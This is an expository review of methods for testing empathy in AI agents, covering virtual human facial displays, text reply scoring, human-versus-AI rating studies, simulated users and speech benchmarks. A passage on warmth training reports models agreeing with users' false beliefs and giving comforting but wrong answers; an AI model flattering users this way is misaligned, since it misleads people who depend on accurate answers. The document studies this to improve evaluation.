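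The objection is weaker when an agent displays the emotion. Barrett and colleagues point out that a computer-generated face has no emotional state behind it, so people's answers can show agreement but not accuracy. For a designer, agreement with the intended meaning is enough. A virtual human's sad face, rather like an emoji, works if the audience understands it as sad, whether or not sad people usually look that way.

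Stereotyped expressions get high recognition rates in forced-choice tests, so a designer who keeps only the best-recognised displays may end up with faces that look theatrical in conversation. *DAVID* also had people rate how natural its altered voices sounded, and asking the same about faces would help designers notice this problem.

### Audiences in different cultures

One audience may understand the emotion a designer intended while another does not. In the studies that Barrett and colleagues review, Trobriand Islanders in the South Pacific saw a threat in a wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners usually label "fear". Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, using their own words, called a scowling face angry 65 per cent of the time. But they also often used "anger" for frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping faces, so the unbiased hit rate would be lower.

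Some people describe what a face is doing instead of what the person feels, for example by saying that someone with wide eyes is "looking". When people gave such answers in some early studies, researchers asked them for an emotion word. This made the answers easier to compare across cultures, but concealed one of the differences between cultures, namely whether people describe a face by its action or by a feeling.

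Many studies have found that people identify emotions better on faces from their own culture. Matsumoto argues in *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage in Judging Emotions* (2002) that studies must meet stricter requirements to justify this conclusion. For an agent's designer, the simpler, practical question is whether the agent's intended users understand its displays.

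Designers can also start from the audience's expectations. In a method called reverse correlation, people see thousands of random combinations of facial movements on a computer-generated head and choose an emotion word for each. The researcher then works out which movements go with each word. Barrett and colleagues describe a study that used this method with British and Chinese participants and found 62 distinct facial patterns, which fell into four broad groups. A designer could use such patterns to give the same virtual human different sad faces for different audiences.

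### Recognisable but inappropriate displays

Suppose a user tells the virtual human that their mother has died, and it scowls. Every viewer might label the face "angry" and use that label for no other display, giving a perfect unbiased hit rate of 1, but few would call the response empathic.

In the Reachy Mini results, better recognition of an emotion did not always mean a more favourable impression of the robot. People recognised anger best, but rated the robot least warm when it displayed anger (2.3 out of 7). They rated it warmest when it displayed amusement (5.2), which they recognised only 43 per cent of the time.

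Rating isolated clips for warmth doesn't solve the problem, because amusement could be rated as warm but would be as bad a response to the death as anger. Anger can also be appropriate. If the user says their employer refused to let them attend the funeral, a flash of anger on their behalf might show that the agent understands.

Testers can show raters what the user said before the agent's display and ask how appropriate the response is. Each display should appear after several different messages. If a sad face averages 6 out of 7 after news of a death and 2 after news of a job offer, raters are judging how well it fits the situation. If a smile averages 5 after both, they are probably rating the smile itself.

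People respond to an expression's context. In an experiment Barrett and colleagues describe, people played a game against virtual humans that all used the same strategy, and they cooperated less with one that smiled after competing than with one that smiled after cooperating. Card players found Max's cheering for them odd, but Lim and Yalçin report that the players' negative emotions decreased when Max responded to their frustration with a calming gesture. People also rated SAL, the early listening agent, as more appropriate than its expressionless versions.

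Rating whether an expression is appropriate comes closer to measuring perceived empathy than identifying the emotion does, but a polite nod can be appropriate without conveying much understanding. Raters should also say how well the agent seemed to understand the user. Asking them to label the emotion afterwards helps to explain a low rating. The designer needs to change a virtual human's sad face if raters thought it looked bored, but needs to make the agent respond less strongly if they saw sadness and thought it excessive for a lost job.

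## Testing empathy in text

A typed reply has no voice, face or gestures, so the agent has to convey empathy through words alone. It can name the feeling a person seems to have, interpret the situation behind it, ask about it, or offer support. If someone writes "I didn't get the job", the agent could reply "That must be disappointing", "You'd been counting on it since spring", "Was it the one near your sister?" or "I can help you look for others tonight". Testers can check whether the reply does any of these things or ask people how empathic it seems, but the two methods don't always give the same result.

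### Scoring a reply with EPITOME

Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, developed a scoring scheme called EPITOME for online forums where untrained volunteers reply to people in distress. Older scales were meant for face-to-face conversations, in which an expressive voice also counts. EPITOME gives a reply three separate scores, each from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The examples below all answer someone who is about to have an anxiety attack:

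| Mechanism | What the reply does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Conveys an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about something the person hasn't said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

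Suppose the user who has lost their job says, "I'm fine, it's only a job", and a chatbot replies, "I'm sad to hear that. It must hurt more than you're letting on. What happened?" The reply scores 2 for emotional reactions because it states an emotion, and 2 for interpretations because it names a feeling the user hadn't mentioned. It scores only 1 for explorations because "What happened?" could follow almost any bad news, whereas a more specific question, such as "Are you dreading telling your family?", would score 2.

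A reply that gives only advice, such as "Check whether they owe you redundancy pay", scores 0 on all three, even if the user wanted practical help and felt well understood. The scale used in *SENSE-7* covers more of this practical support, because two of its seven dimensions are whether a response is appropriate and whether it expresses a wish to help.

EPITOME can also overrate chatbots, because Sharma and colleagues designed it for human supporters. Saying "I feel really sad for you" earns full marks, as does describing a similar experience of one's own, but a chatbot could lose marks for either on the observer scale ESHCC.

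Eight trained crowdworkers used EPITOME to score 10,143 forum replies. Their agreement averaged 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 71 per cent of the replies contained no interpretation, 76 per cent contained no exploration, and only 6 per cent contained a strong emotional reaction. An AI system could therefore express more empathy than the average reply even if it were not especially empathic.

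These scores measure what Sharma and colleagues call expressed empathy, which may differ from the empathy the recipient perceives. The researchers didn't ask the original posters for ratings, because asking people in distress is difficult and ethically risky.

### What text removes from the example

A transcript omits tone of voice, so "I'm fine, it's only a job" could come from someone who disliked the job or from someone trying not to cry. The word "only" weakly hints at the second reading. If the agent replies, "It must hurt more than you're letting on", it is guessing, and an annotator who sees the same transcript can't check the guess.

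A fair test of text-based empathy gives the raters and the chatbot the same written words. If the raters hear a recording but the chatbot gets only the transcript, they will mark it down for missing vocal cues it never received. For example, "Glad you're taking it so well" would be a reasonable reply to a transcript in which the speaker seems to be coping, but a bad one if the speaker sounds upset in the recording.

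### Outside readers prefer AI replies

Many comparisons of human and AI empathy use third-person ratings of single replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four such experiments with 556 people in total. Participants read short first-person accounts of good or bad experiences, each followed by one human reply and one from GPT-4. They rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5 and chose the better reply.

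In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five best of ten online writers, and participants didn't know which replies were GPT-4's. They gave GPT-4's replies an average rating of 4.08 and the writers' replies 3.50, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations. In the third experiment, the human replies came from volunteers at a crisis helpline. When participants didn't know who had written each reply, they rated GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher and chose them 74 per cent of the time. When they did know, they rated GPT-4's replies 0.38 points higher and chose them 62 per cent of the time.

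The crisis volunteers may have been a weaker comparison than they sound. They were trained for telephone calls, where they can use their voice and ask follow-up questions, but here they wrote a single reply to a stranger's story. Raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected online writers.

AI's lead over humans depends on the quality of the human replies. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, had people imagine themselves in upsetting situations and rate labelled replies on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o's replies scored about 0.8 points higher than those of undergraduate research assistants. In another experiment, which reused replies from the selected writers and crisis volunteers, AI led by only about 0.2 points.

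### Users in conversation rated chatbots lower

First-person ratings after a conversation have produced the opposite result. *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 155 text conversations from two datasets, 96 with GPT-based chatbots and 59 between two people. Crowdworkers read a news article, wrote about it and discussed it with their partner. They then rated from 1 to 7 whether the partner "had genuine empathy". Human partners averaged 5.42 and chatbots 4.04.

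On other questions, scored from 0 to 4, humans outscored chatbots most on affective empathy (2.37 versus 1.62) and least on cognitive empathy (2.66 versus 2.33). Users felt equally close to both kinds of partner. At the same level of perceived empathy, they rated conversations with chatbots as better overall than those with humans, though this difference shrank as perceived empathy rose.

Liu and colleagues also scored the conversations with models trained on EPITOME. The chatbots scored higher than people for expressing feeling ("emotional reactions", 0.52 against 0.32) but much lower for expressing understanding ("interpretations", 0.07 against 0.31). However, none of the three EPITOME scores had a correlation above 0.25 with users' ratings of either chatbots or people. The models were trained on text from mental health forums, so they may work less well on chats about the news. Even so,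 the weak correlations are a reason not to use expressed empathy as a measure of perceived empathy.

### Why the results conflict

The age of the models explains little of the difference between the two results. Ovsyannikova and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 that took part in 77 of the 96 chatbot conversations. The other 19 used the older GPT-3.5. Even if users had given all 19 GPT-3.5 conversations the lowest possible rating, the GPT-4 chatbots would have averaged only about 4.8, still well below the human partners. Much newer models have since replaced both, so neither result shows how a current chatbot would do.

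Rater perspective can't be the whole explanation either, because recipients sometimes prefer AI replies too. In *AI can help people feel heard*, by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), people described a difficult situation of their own and later received a reply. AI replies made them feel more heard than human ones did. Wenger and colleagues found something similar in their fourth study, where 140 people rated replies to real events in their lives. AI replies scored 0.26 points higher out of 7 for empathy, even though the participants knew who had written them.

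Length may have contributed. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which health professionals found a chatbot's answers to medical questions more empathic than physicians', but the chatbot's answers were also longer. Liu and colleagues' chatbots had instructions to write at most two sentences at a time, which leaves little room to name a feeling, interpret it and ask about it. But AI replies can do well without being longer. According to the teaching notes *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, Yin and colleagues adjusted their AI replies to the median length of the human ones.

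The task probably matters more. In the single-reply studies, the writer's only task was to comfort or congratulate someone. In Liu and colleagues' conversations, two strangers discussed a news article, and neither necessarily needed support. The chatbot was instructed to respond to an opening greeting by asking what the user thought of the article, not how they were feeling. One question also asked whether the partner could identify with the situation in the article, which is easier to believe of a person.

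The word "genuine" could have lowered the chatbots' scores as well. Each of their messages began with "Bot:", and a user might feel understood by a bot but still deny that it has genuine empathy. This would fit the larger gap for affective empathy. The labels may not explain the whole gap, though, because GPT-4o also rated the chatbots as less empathic when it wasn't told which partners were bots. Its scores hardly correlated with the users' (0.07), so this is weak evidence.

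Testing a whole conversation can also reveal faults that are hard to see in a single reply. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) had 500 people rate 593 human and AI replies to people seeking support. The AI replies were popular but formulaic. Users would probably notice the formula over a 15-turn chat, even if they missed it in one reply. In SENSE-7's 695 conversations, a single poor turn substantially lowered the user's rating of the whole conversation, and a longer conversation has more turns that could go wrong.

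Liu and colleagues' study differed from the single-reply studies in all these ways at once, so it can't show which difference mattered most. A better test would have people discuss their own problems with either a chatbot or a person and then rate their partner, while outside readers rate the same transcripts. If readers preferred the chatbot and users preferred the person, the rater's perspective would be a much more convincing explanation.

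### What an AI label changes

Studies use labels in several ways, and each answers a different question:

| What people rate | What they are told | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI replies | Nothing about the author | Whose words seem more empathic? |
| Human and AI replies | The true author | Whose replies seem more empathic when people know the source? |
| AI replies only | "Human" or "AI", at random | How much does belief about the source matter? |
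| Human and AI replies | Either label on either kind of reply | How much do the words and the label each contribute? |

Yin and colleagues used the last design and found that AI replies made people feel more heard, but an AI label made them feel less heard. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that the two effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate.

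Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI in nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI system wrote every reply, but some participants were told that a person had written theirs. Those participants rated their replies as more empathic and supportive than the others did. People who suspected that AI had helped the supposed human rated the reply lower, even though nobody had suggested this to them.

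In the first of the nine studies, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. People rated replies labelled as human 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than replies labelled as AI. With an effect of that size, a random person who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the AI label about 60 per cent of the time. These details come from *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a student project that repeated the experiment with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The human label still raised empathy ratings, by 0.47 standard deviations.

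Labelling a reply as human or AI matters most when the reply claims to share a feeling or to care. Rubin and colleagues found that such replies accounted for most of the label's effect, and in Zhao's study the difference in cognitive empathy was not statistically significant. An agent that people know is a machine may therefore do better with "It sounds as though it mattered to you" than with "I'm heartbroken for you".

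People may see advice as less empathic when they believe an AI was involved, even if a human was involved too. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled "human" as more empathic than advice labelled "AI", by 0.27 standard deviations. They rated advice labelled "human + AI" as no more empathic than advice labelled "AI".

True labels have sometimes changed which source readers rate higher. They more than halved GPT-4's lead over the crisis volunteers but didn't remove it. In a study of therapy transcripts described in PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, readers preferred the AI transcripts until they learned who had written them, and then rated the human ones much higher.

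People may also avoid a source they rate highly. Wenger and colleagues asked participants to choose between a human and an AI reply before seeing either. Participants chose the human in 57 to 62 per cent of cases, but gave the AI replies higher ratings when they chose AI. Since they rated only the source they had picked for each situation, they may have saved AI for situations they thought it would handle well. Empathy ratings alone would not have shown the preference for human replies.

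### Simulated users

Conversations with real people are slow to collect, and it would be wrong to test a bad chatbot on someone in distress. Some researchers therefore have one language model play the user while another responds. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind that tracks the simulated user's mood.

The simulated user starts with a personality, a background story, a goal, a hidden intention and a numerical mood score. In a version of the job example, the hidden intention might be to have someone listen before giving any advice. After each reply from the chatbot, the model playing the user works out how that character would react and updates the score:

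new mood = *f*(character and intentions, conversation so far, previous mood)

It then writes the character's private thoughts and next message to fit the new mood. A list of job websites would probably lower the mood score of a user who wants to be heard, while a question about what the job had meant to them might raise it. The mood score at the end of the conversation is the chatbot's score.

Zhang and colleagues tested 18 models on 100 scenarios. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored highest, at 79.9, while the August 2024 version scored 31.8. The test clearly separates models, but it is harder to know whether users would notice the same difference.

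The mood scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire for therapy clients, but no clients took part. DeepSeek-V3 played the user, wrote the user's private thoughts and then rated those thoughts on the questionnaire, so the correlation mainly shows that DeepSeek-V3 was consistent with itself. More reassuringly, the rankings stayed similar when other models played the user, with correlations of at least 0.84.

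Zhang and colleagues also asked four people whether the user's mood should have gone up or down at 100 points in the conversations. The simulation matched the majority's answer 90 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that it usually gets the direction right, but the four people were observers, and they didn't check the size of the changes or the final scores.

Simulated users can also be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on practical tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback than the people did. Emotional support may differ from practical tasks, but an overly cooperative simulator would fail to represent a user who says "I'm fine" and means the opposite.

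*Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) found that an AI judge scored chatbots lower when the simulated users were more varied. Two graduate students in clinical psychology checked 60 of the conversations to see whether the judge was penalising the chatbots for having difficult users. On one skill, identification, the students' scores fell even more than the judge's, by 1.17 points against 0.73 on a five-point scale. A chatbot's score depends partly on how difficult its simulated users are, so scores from different simulators aren't directly comparable.

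Newer tests also consider how the user's mood changes during a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes EMPA, which scores both the outcome and how efficiently and steadily the chatbot improves the user's state. *EmoHarbor* (2026) argues that tests should also judge whether support suits the particular user. Otherwise, a chatbot that comforts everyone in the same way could score well.

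### Whether training for empathy costs accuracy

A chatbot could seem more empathic by telling people what they want to hear. If the user who lost their job asks, "They can't stop my health insurance, can they?", the comforting answer may be false. In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues reported that training language models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

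Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, point out that any extra training can make a model worse at tasks the training doesn't cover. They therefore added a control. They trained models on 15,870 public ChatGPT conversations, either with the original replies or with the replies rewritten to be warm. If warmth causes the damage, the warm version should do worse than the neutral one:

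| Model | Test | Before training | Neutral training | Warm training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| | Trivia | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| | Empathy score | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | 83% | 84% | 80% |
| | Trivia | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| | Empathy score | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Maths | 82% | 55% | 59% |
| | Trivia | 49% | 35% | 44% |
| | Empathy score | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

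Warm training raised empathy scores by about one point compared with neutral training, but it had no consistent effect on accuracy. Llama and Qwen did slightly worse on trivia with warm training, while DeepSeek did better on both trivia and maths. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the extra training itself. GPT-4o, not users, rated the models' empathy, so the scores don't show that people would find the warm models more empathic.

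Shi and colleagues' other results are less favourable to warmth. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its trivia score fell from 73 to 62 per cent. They had not trained the model, so the drop can't be a side effect of training. The score did not fall when they instructed the model to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts.

They also trained models on examples closer to the test tasks, with replies that were always warm or adapted to the task. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, Llama scored 27 per cent with constant warmth and 42 per cent with an adapted tone. The other two models also did worse with constant warmth. All of these models are small or old by current standards, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones. Testers can check for this effect by including questions like the one about health insurance, where the kindest-sounding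 answer is wrong, and scoring each reply for both empathy and accuracy.

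## Testing empathy in voice

A voice assistant's tone can make "It sounds as though it mattered to you" seem concerned or bored. The assistant may also detect a shake in the user's voice when they say "I'm fine, it's only a job." A full test of empathy in voice has to check both whether the agent responds to how the user speaks and whether its own voice seems empathic. Many published scores cover only one of these.

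### What an empathetic voice sounds like

Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Detecting Empathy in Speech*, looked for measurable differences between empathetic and neutral speech. Working at Columbia University, they collected 346 English YouTube videos, such as therapy sessions, interviews and films. Annotators divided 65 of these into 1,718 short segments, mostly single sentences, and labelled 771 empathetic and 947 neutral. The researchers then measured 12 features of each segment with Praat, a speech-analysis program. The table shows eight of them, with the published t-values converted into standard deviations:

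| Feature | What it measures | Empathetic speech compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pitch | How fast the vocal folds vibrate | 0.56 lower |
| Mean intensity | Loudness | 0.51 lower |
| Variation in intensity | How much the loudness changes | 0.28 higher |
| Jitter | Irregular timing from one vibration to the next | 0.21 higher |
| Speaking rate | Words per second | 0.17 lower |
| Shimmer | Irregular strength from one vibration to the next | 0.16 higher |
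| Variation in pitch | How much the pitch changes | 0.15 lower |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | How much of the sound is clear tone, not noise | No clear difference |

The other four features are the minimum and maximum of pitch and intensity. All four were lower in empathetic speech, though the difference in maximum pitch could be due to chance.

The empathetic segments were lower in pitch, quieter and a little slower on average, which Chen and colleagues liken to a "therapist tone". They also link the higher jitter and shimmer to a calming, breathy voice. The evidence for breathiness is weaker, because breath adds noise, which should have reduced the harmonics-to-noise ratio.

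The study compared empathetic and neutral segments without matching them by speaker. If more of the empathetic segments came from men, their average pitch would be lower for that reason alone. Loudness in a YouTube video also depends on the microphone. An earlier study of Italian call-centre conversations, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that both men and women spoke at a lower pitch and more quietly when being empathetic, so the speaker's sex probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the annotators judged what people said as well as how they said it, so some labels may reflect the words rather than the voice.

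Chen and colleagues also trained models to tell the two kinds of segment apart. A model that received only the words was right 53 per cent of the time, and one that received the words and 384 acoustic measurements was right 78 per cent of the time. They conclude that text alone may not be enough to convey empathy. However, the segments lasted only three seconds on average and contained few words (one empathetic example was "Hey, we all do"), which put the text-only model at a disadvantage.

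The improvement is also less impressive than it looks. The models' separate accuracies for empathetic and neutral speech imply that about 65 per cent of the test segments were empathetic, so a model that always answered "empathetic" would have matched that accuracy. A simpler model with only the 12 Praat features got 54 per cent on a balanced set, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The average differences in the table are real, but they don't reliably predict whether a given sentence sounds empathetic.

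### Listening to synthetic voices

Researchers have to change an agent's voice and ask listeners to find out whether a lower or slower voice makes it seem more empathic. Sanjeewa (2025), in *Perception of Empathy in Mental Health Care Through Voice-Based Conversational Agent Prototypes*, did this with 306 psychology students in Australia. They heard staged calls to a mental-health helpline in which a synthetic voice answered the caller. The research team designed nine female voices to convey low, medium or high empathy. Each student heard three at random and rated them on a single 0-to-10 scale and a seven-item questionnaire.

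The high-empathy voices scored 0.82 points higher than the low-empathy voices on the single scale. Listeners didn't reliably distinguish the medium voices from either the high or the low ones. Differences between individual voices accounted for only 2.5 per cent of the variation in these ratings, compared with 46 per cent for differences between listeners. On the questionnaire, the figures were 1.5 and 63 per cent.

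These results could mean that people are not very sensitive to empathy in a voice, or that the software couldn't produce clear enough differences. The research team had decided which voices were "medium", so listeners may have had good reason to disagree. The comparison also used only nine voices, so one unusually pleasant or irritating voice could change the result. Listeners differed widely from one another, which is a strong reason for similar tests to have each person rate every version of the agent.

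A synthetic voice may also fail to convey the emotion its designers intended. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A barrier or a booster?*, compared human and cloned voices in Mandarin. A broadcasting student recorded 14 neutral sentences, such as "A plane flying in the sky", in happy, sad, angry and fearful voices. An open-source AI model then converted the recordings into other people's voices, using this formula to carry over the emotional movement of the pitch:

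new pitch = *c* × (recorded pitch − original speaker's neutral average) + new speaker's neutral average

Suppose the original speaker's pitch averages 220 hertz (vibrations per second) in neutral speech and rises to 260 when she is happy. If the new speaker's neutral average is 180 and *c* is 1, the cloned voice rises by the same 40 hertz, to 220. If *c* is 0, it stays at 180 and the pitch conveys no emotion.

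Seventeen listeners chose which of the four emotions they heard. They recognised happiness, anger and sadness more accurately in the human voice than in the cloned ones. The gap was largest for happiness, where the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high for the human voice. For anger and sadness the odds were about twice as high, and for fear the difference could be due to chance.

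The study shows that copying the pitch of an emotional voice may not be enough to convey the emotion. For example, an assistant with a cloned voice could congratulate a user in the right words but not sound happy for them. The study used only one human speaker and one conversion model, so it doesn't show that AI voices in general convey emotion poorly. It also measured emotion recognition rather than perceived empathy.

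### Keeping the words the same

If a user sobs "I've just lost my job", a model can give a sympathetic reply from the words alone. To test whether it also responds to the voice, researchers can keep the words the same and change only the delivery. For example, "I got my test results back today" could be good or bad news, and the speaker's voice is the best clue. A system that transcribes speech before replying has no basis for answering a happy speaker differently from a sad one.

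*EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this principle. GPT-4o wrote short lines for a user to say, and three of the researchers kept the 1,137 that they all considered neutral in wording and open to different meanings in different voices. Speech software then produced each line in a target style, an alternative style and a neutral style. For the line about test results, the target was a sad voice and the alternative a happy one. The benchmark has 3,356 recordings, slightly fewer than three per line, because lines that test whether a model notices the speaker's gender have no neutral version.

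Some of the lines are not neutral, such as "I've done everything that's been asked of me, and still nothing changes." Even for the neutral recording of this line, the benchmark's model answer expresses sympathy for the user's frustration, so the words alone evidently convey the feeling. Testing models on only the transcripts would show how many lines have this problem.

The benchmark tests 39 vocal attributes. Many are relevant to empathy, such as emotions, sobbing, sighing and whispering, but others are the speaker's age or gender, or background sounds such as rain. A reply can use these without being empathic. When an elderly-sounding user can't find their missed calls, the model answer addresses them as "honored elder", which some users would find patronising.

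EchoMind uses the same recordings for three levels of task:

| Level | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Transcribes the words and answers questions about the voice | Is the speaker shouting, gasping, sobbing or hoarse? |
| Reasoning | Combines the words with the voice | Which of four replies is the most empathetic? |
| Conversation | Composes its own reply | Respond to "I got my test results back today" |

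The conversation task goes further than EmoSBench, in which models only grade somebody else's reply.

### How 12 speech models did

Zhou and colleagues tested 11 open models and one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, all of which are now old. Most transcribed the words well, but interpreting the voice was harder. GPT-4o-Audio did best, scoring 66 per cent on questions about the voice and 68 per cent on reasoning. Asked to pick the most empathetic of four replies, it scored 59 per cent. The average was 38 per cent, and guessing would get 25 per cent.

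In the conversation task, GPT-4o scored the text of each reply from 1 to 5. GPT-4o-Audio got 4.37 for fitting the context but only 3.42 for using the information in the user's voice, and no model reached 4 on the second measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the audio replies of the models that could speak for vocal empathy. GPT-4o-Audio again did best, with 3.34 out of 5.

These scores are each model's best from three prompts. Seven of the 12 models used vocal information most effectively when the prompt told them to consider the user's voice or the background sounds. A user who just starts talking gives no such instruction, so the scores may overstate how well those models respond in ordinary use.

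The models also did worse with human speech than with synthetic speech. Two voice actors recorded 491 of the lines, and Zhou and colleagues compared the three best models' replies to these recordings with their replies to the synthetic versions. With the human recordings, scores averaged 0.35 points lower for coughs, sighs, laughs and similar sounds, but only 0.09 points lower for emotions.

A model may give a poor reply because it didn't notice the sobbing or because it noticed but didn't know how to respond. To separate these faults, Zhou and colleagues gave three models the recording and also told them what the vocal cue was:

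| Model | Using information in the voice | With the cue supplied | Vocal empathy | With the cue supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.92 | 3.68 | 3.24 | 3.75 |
| Step-Audio | 3.09 | 4.19 | 3.20 | 4.04 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.42 | 4.45 | 3.34 | 4.42 |

All three improved, so part of the problem was failing to recognise the cue. But a model that has been told "the speaker is sobbing" can raise its first score just by mentioning the sobbing. The gains in vocal empathy are also uncertain because they were scored by an AI judge that people disagreed with.

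### People disagreed with the AI judge

Zhou and colleagues asked three people to rate a sample of the replies, using the same criteria as the AI judges:

| Model | Vocal empathy: AI judge | Vocal empathy: people | Naturalness of wording: AI judge | Naturalness of wording: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.27 | 3.73 | 4.21 | 4.06 |
| Step-Audio | 3.35 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 4.57 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.34 | 2.49 | 4.74 | 3.73 |

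The AI judge's vocal-empathy scores for the models were within 0.08 points of one another, while people's scores were spread over 1.66 points, with GPT-4o-Audio far behind. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement about GPT-4o-Audio but still conclude that the results as a whole support automatic scoring. That conclusion is too generous for vocal empathy, because a developer choosing between these models would have learned almost nothing from the AI judge.

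The human raters mainly objected that GPT-4o-Audio's replies were long and formal, and that its voice was less soft and warm than the others. A warm voice can contribute to perceived empathy, but it can also produce a halo effect.

Human raters also judged how much each model changed its reply when the same words came in a different voice. GPT-4o-Audio adapted most, with 3.50 out of 5, followed by Step-Audio with 3.27 and Qwen2.5-Omni with 3.10. Yet GPT-4o-Audio got the lowest rating for vocal empathy, which makes a halo effect more plausible. The raters may have been judging the general character of its voice more than its response to the user.

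The raters also didn't agree closely with one another. Their agreement on vocal empathy was 0.51 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.53 for Step-Audio and 0.38 for GPT-4o-Audio. The AI judge's agreement with them on GPT-4o-Audio was 0.34, nearly as high as their agreement with each other. The judge may therefore have ranked the replies much as a human rater would, but not lowered its scores for the formal voice they all shared.

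### Whether an empathic voice should copy the user's

EchoMind's vocal-empathy score also rests partly on the questionable idea that empathy means matching the speaker's emotion. To get 5 points, the reply's emotional intensity, pitch, rhythm and tone must "highly match the speaker's state", and a reply in the opposite style gets 2. The criteria also mention "appropriate care", but a judge who applied the matching criterion literally would reward an assistant for answering an angry user angrily.

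EchoMind's own model answers don't follow this rule consistently. When a user angrily says that nothing changes, the recommended voice is calm and compassionate, which could lose marks for not matching the user's. When a child shouts "I finished the test already, can I go outside now?", the recommended voice is "serious and commanding", and the reply tells the child to be quieter. The second voice is a closer match, but few people would call it more empathic.

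Copying the user's tone probably works better for some emotions than others. A user with good news may want the assistant to sound excited too, while a panicking user probably needs a steadier voice than their own. Copying a speaker's facial expressions also worked less well for a virtual human when the story became complicated.

In *Sympatheia*, Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a voice assistant to respond supportively instead of simply copying the user's emotion. The training data paired sad users with gentle reassurance, for example, and angry users with "grounded validation". People rated the emotional appropriateness of its replies at 3.86, compared with 3.32 for the next-best model, Qwen3-Omni. This doesn't prove that support works better than copying, because the researchers didn't train a version that copied, and Sympatheia differed from the other models in many ways.

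Sympatheia's voice did match the user's in one respect, as its replies tended to be higher in pitch when the user's emotion was more energetic (a correlation of 0.40, compared with at most 0.18 for the six other models). An assistant can apparently adjust to a user's energy without copying the emotion itself. Measuring replies this way can show whether a voice adapts at all without needing a judge, but it can't show whether the change is welcome.

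A direct test would record the same reply in a voice that matches the user's emotion and in a calm, warm voice, then play both versions to listeners after they hear an angry, frightened, sad or happy user. If listeners preferred the matching voice only for happiness, a score based on matching would be wrong for anger, fear and sadness.

### Judging wording and tone together

*VocalBench-zh* (2025), a Mandarin benchmark, uses a stricter standard, under which a reply counts as empathetic only if both its wording and its tone are. Pass rates for the 14 speech models ranged from 31 to 58 per cent, with GLM-4-Voice the highest. A more capable language model doesn't necessarily produce a more empathetic spoken reply. Qwen3-Omni had the highest scores for knowledge, reasoning and ordinary conversation, but passed only 40.0 per cent of the time.

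A combined pass rate doesn't show whether a reply failed because of its words or its voice. Qwen3-Omni scored 4.985 out of 5 for the content of its replies in ordinary conversation, so its wording is unlikely to be the main problem. Confirming this would require separate scores for wording and tone.

The benchmark also included a system that transcribed the user's speech, sent the text to a language model and read the answer aloud. It passed 40.5 per cent of the time, about the same as Qwen3-Omni, even though the language model never received the user's tone of voice. This was possible because the users' words were emotional too. Unlike EchoMind, the benchmark doesn't separately test whether a model uses the user's tone of voice.

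### When the words and the voice conflict

A user's emotion is harder to recognize when they say "I'm fine, it's only a job" in a shaking voice than when they say something neutral, because the words are misleading. *EchoChat* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes such conflicts in a benchmark called EchoEval. Twenty professional actors recorded 1,000 items, and the researchers kept a recording only if three annotators agreed that it conveyed the intended emotion. In 220 items, the words and voice conflict, as in sarcasm or self-mockery. In another 220, the words are neutral and only the voice conveys emotion. The rest cover implied emotions, intense emotions and emotions that change partway through.

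Models first describe what they perceive in the recording, and GPT-4o compares the description with expert notes. A model that misses the conflict in a sarcastic remark can't score more than 7 out of 10. The 13 models averaged 4.8 on conflicting items, 5.1 on neutral wording and 7.2 on intense emotions. Qwen3-Omni scored 5.90, 5.83 and 8.64 respectively. Models that recognise strong emotions well can still miss subtler signals in ordinary conversation.

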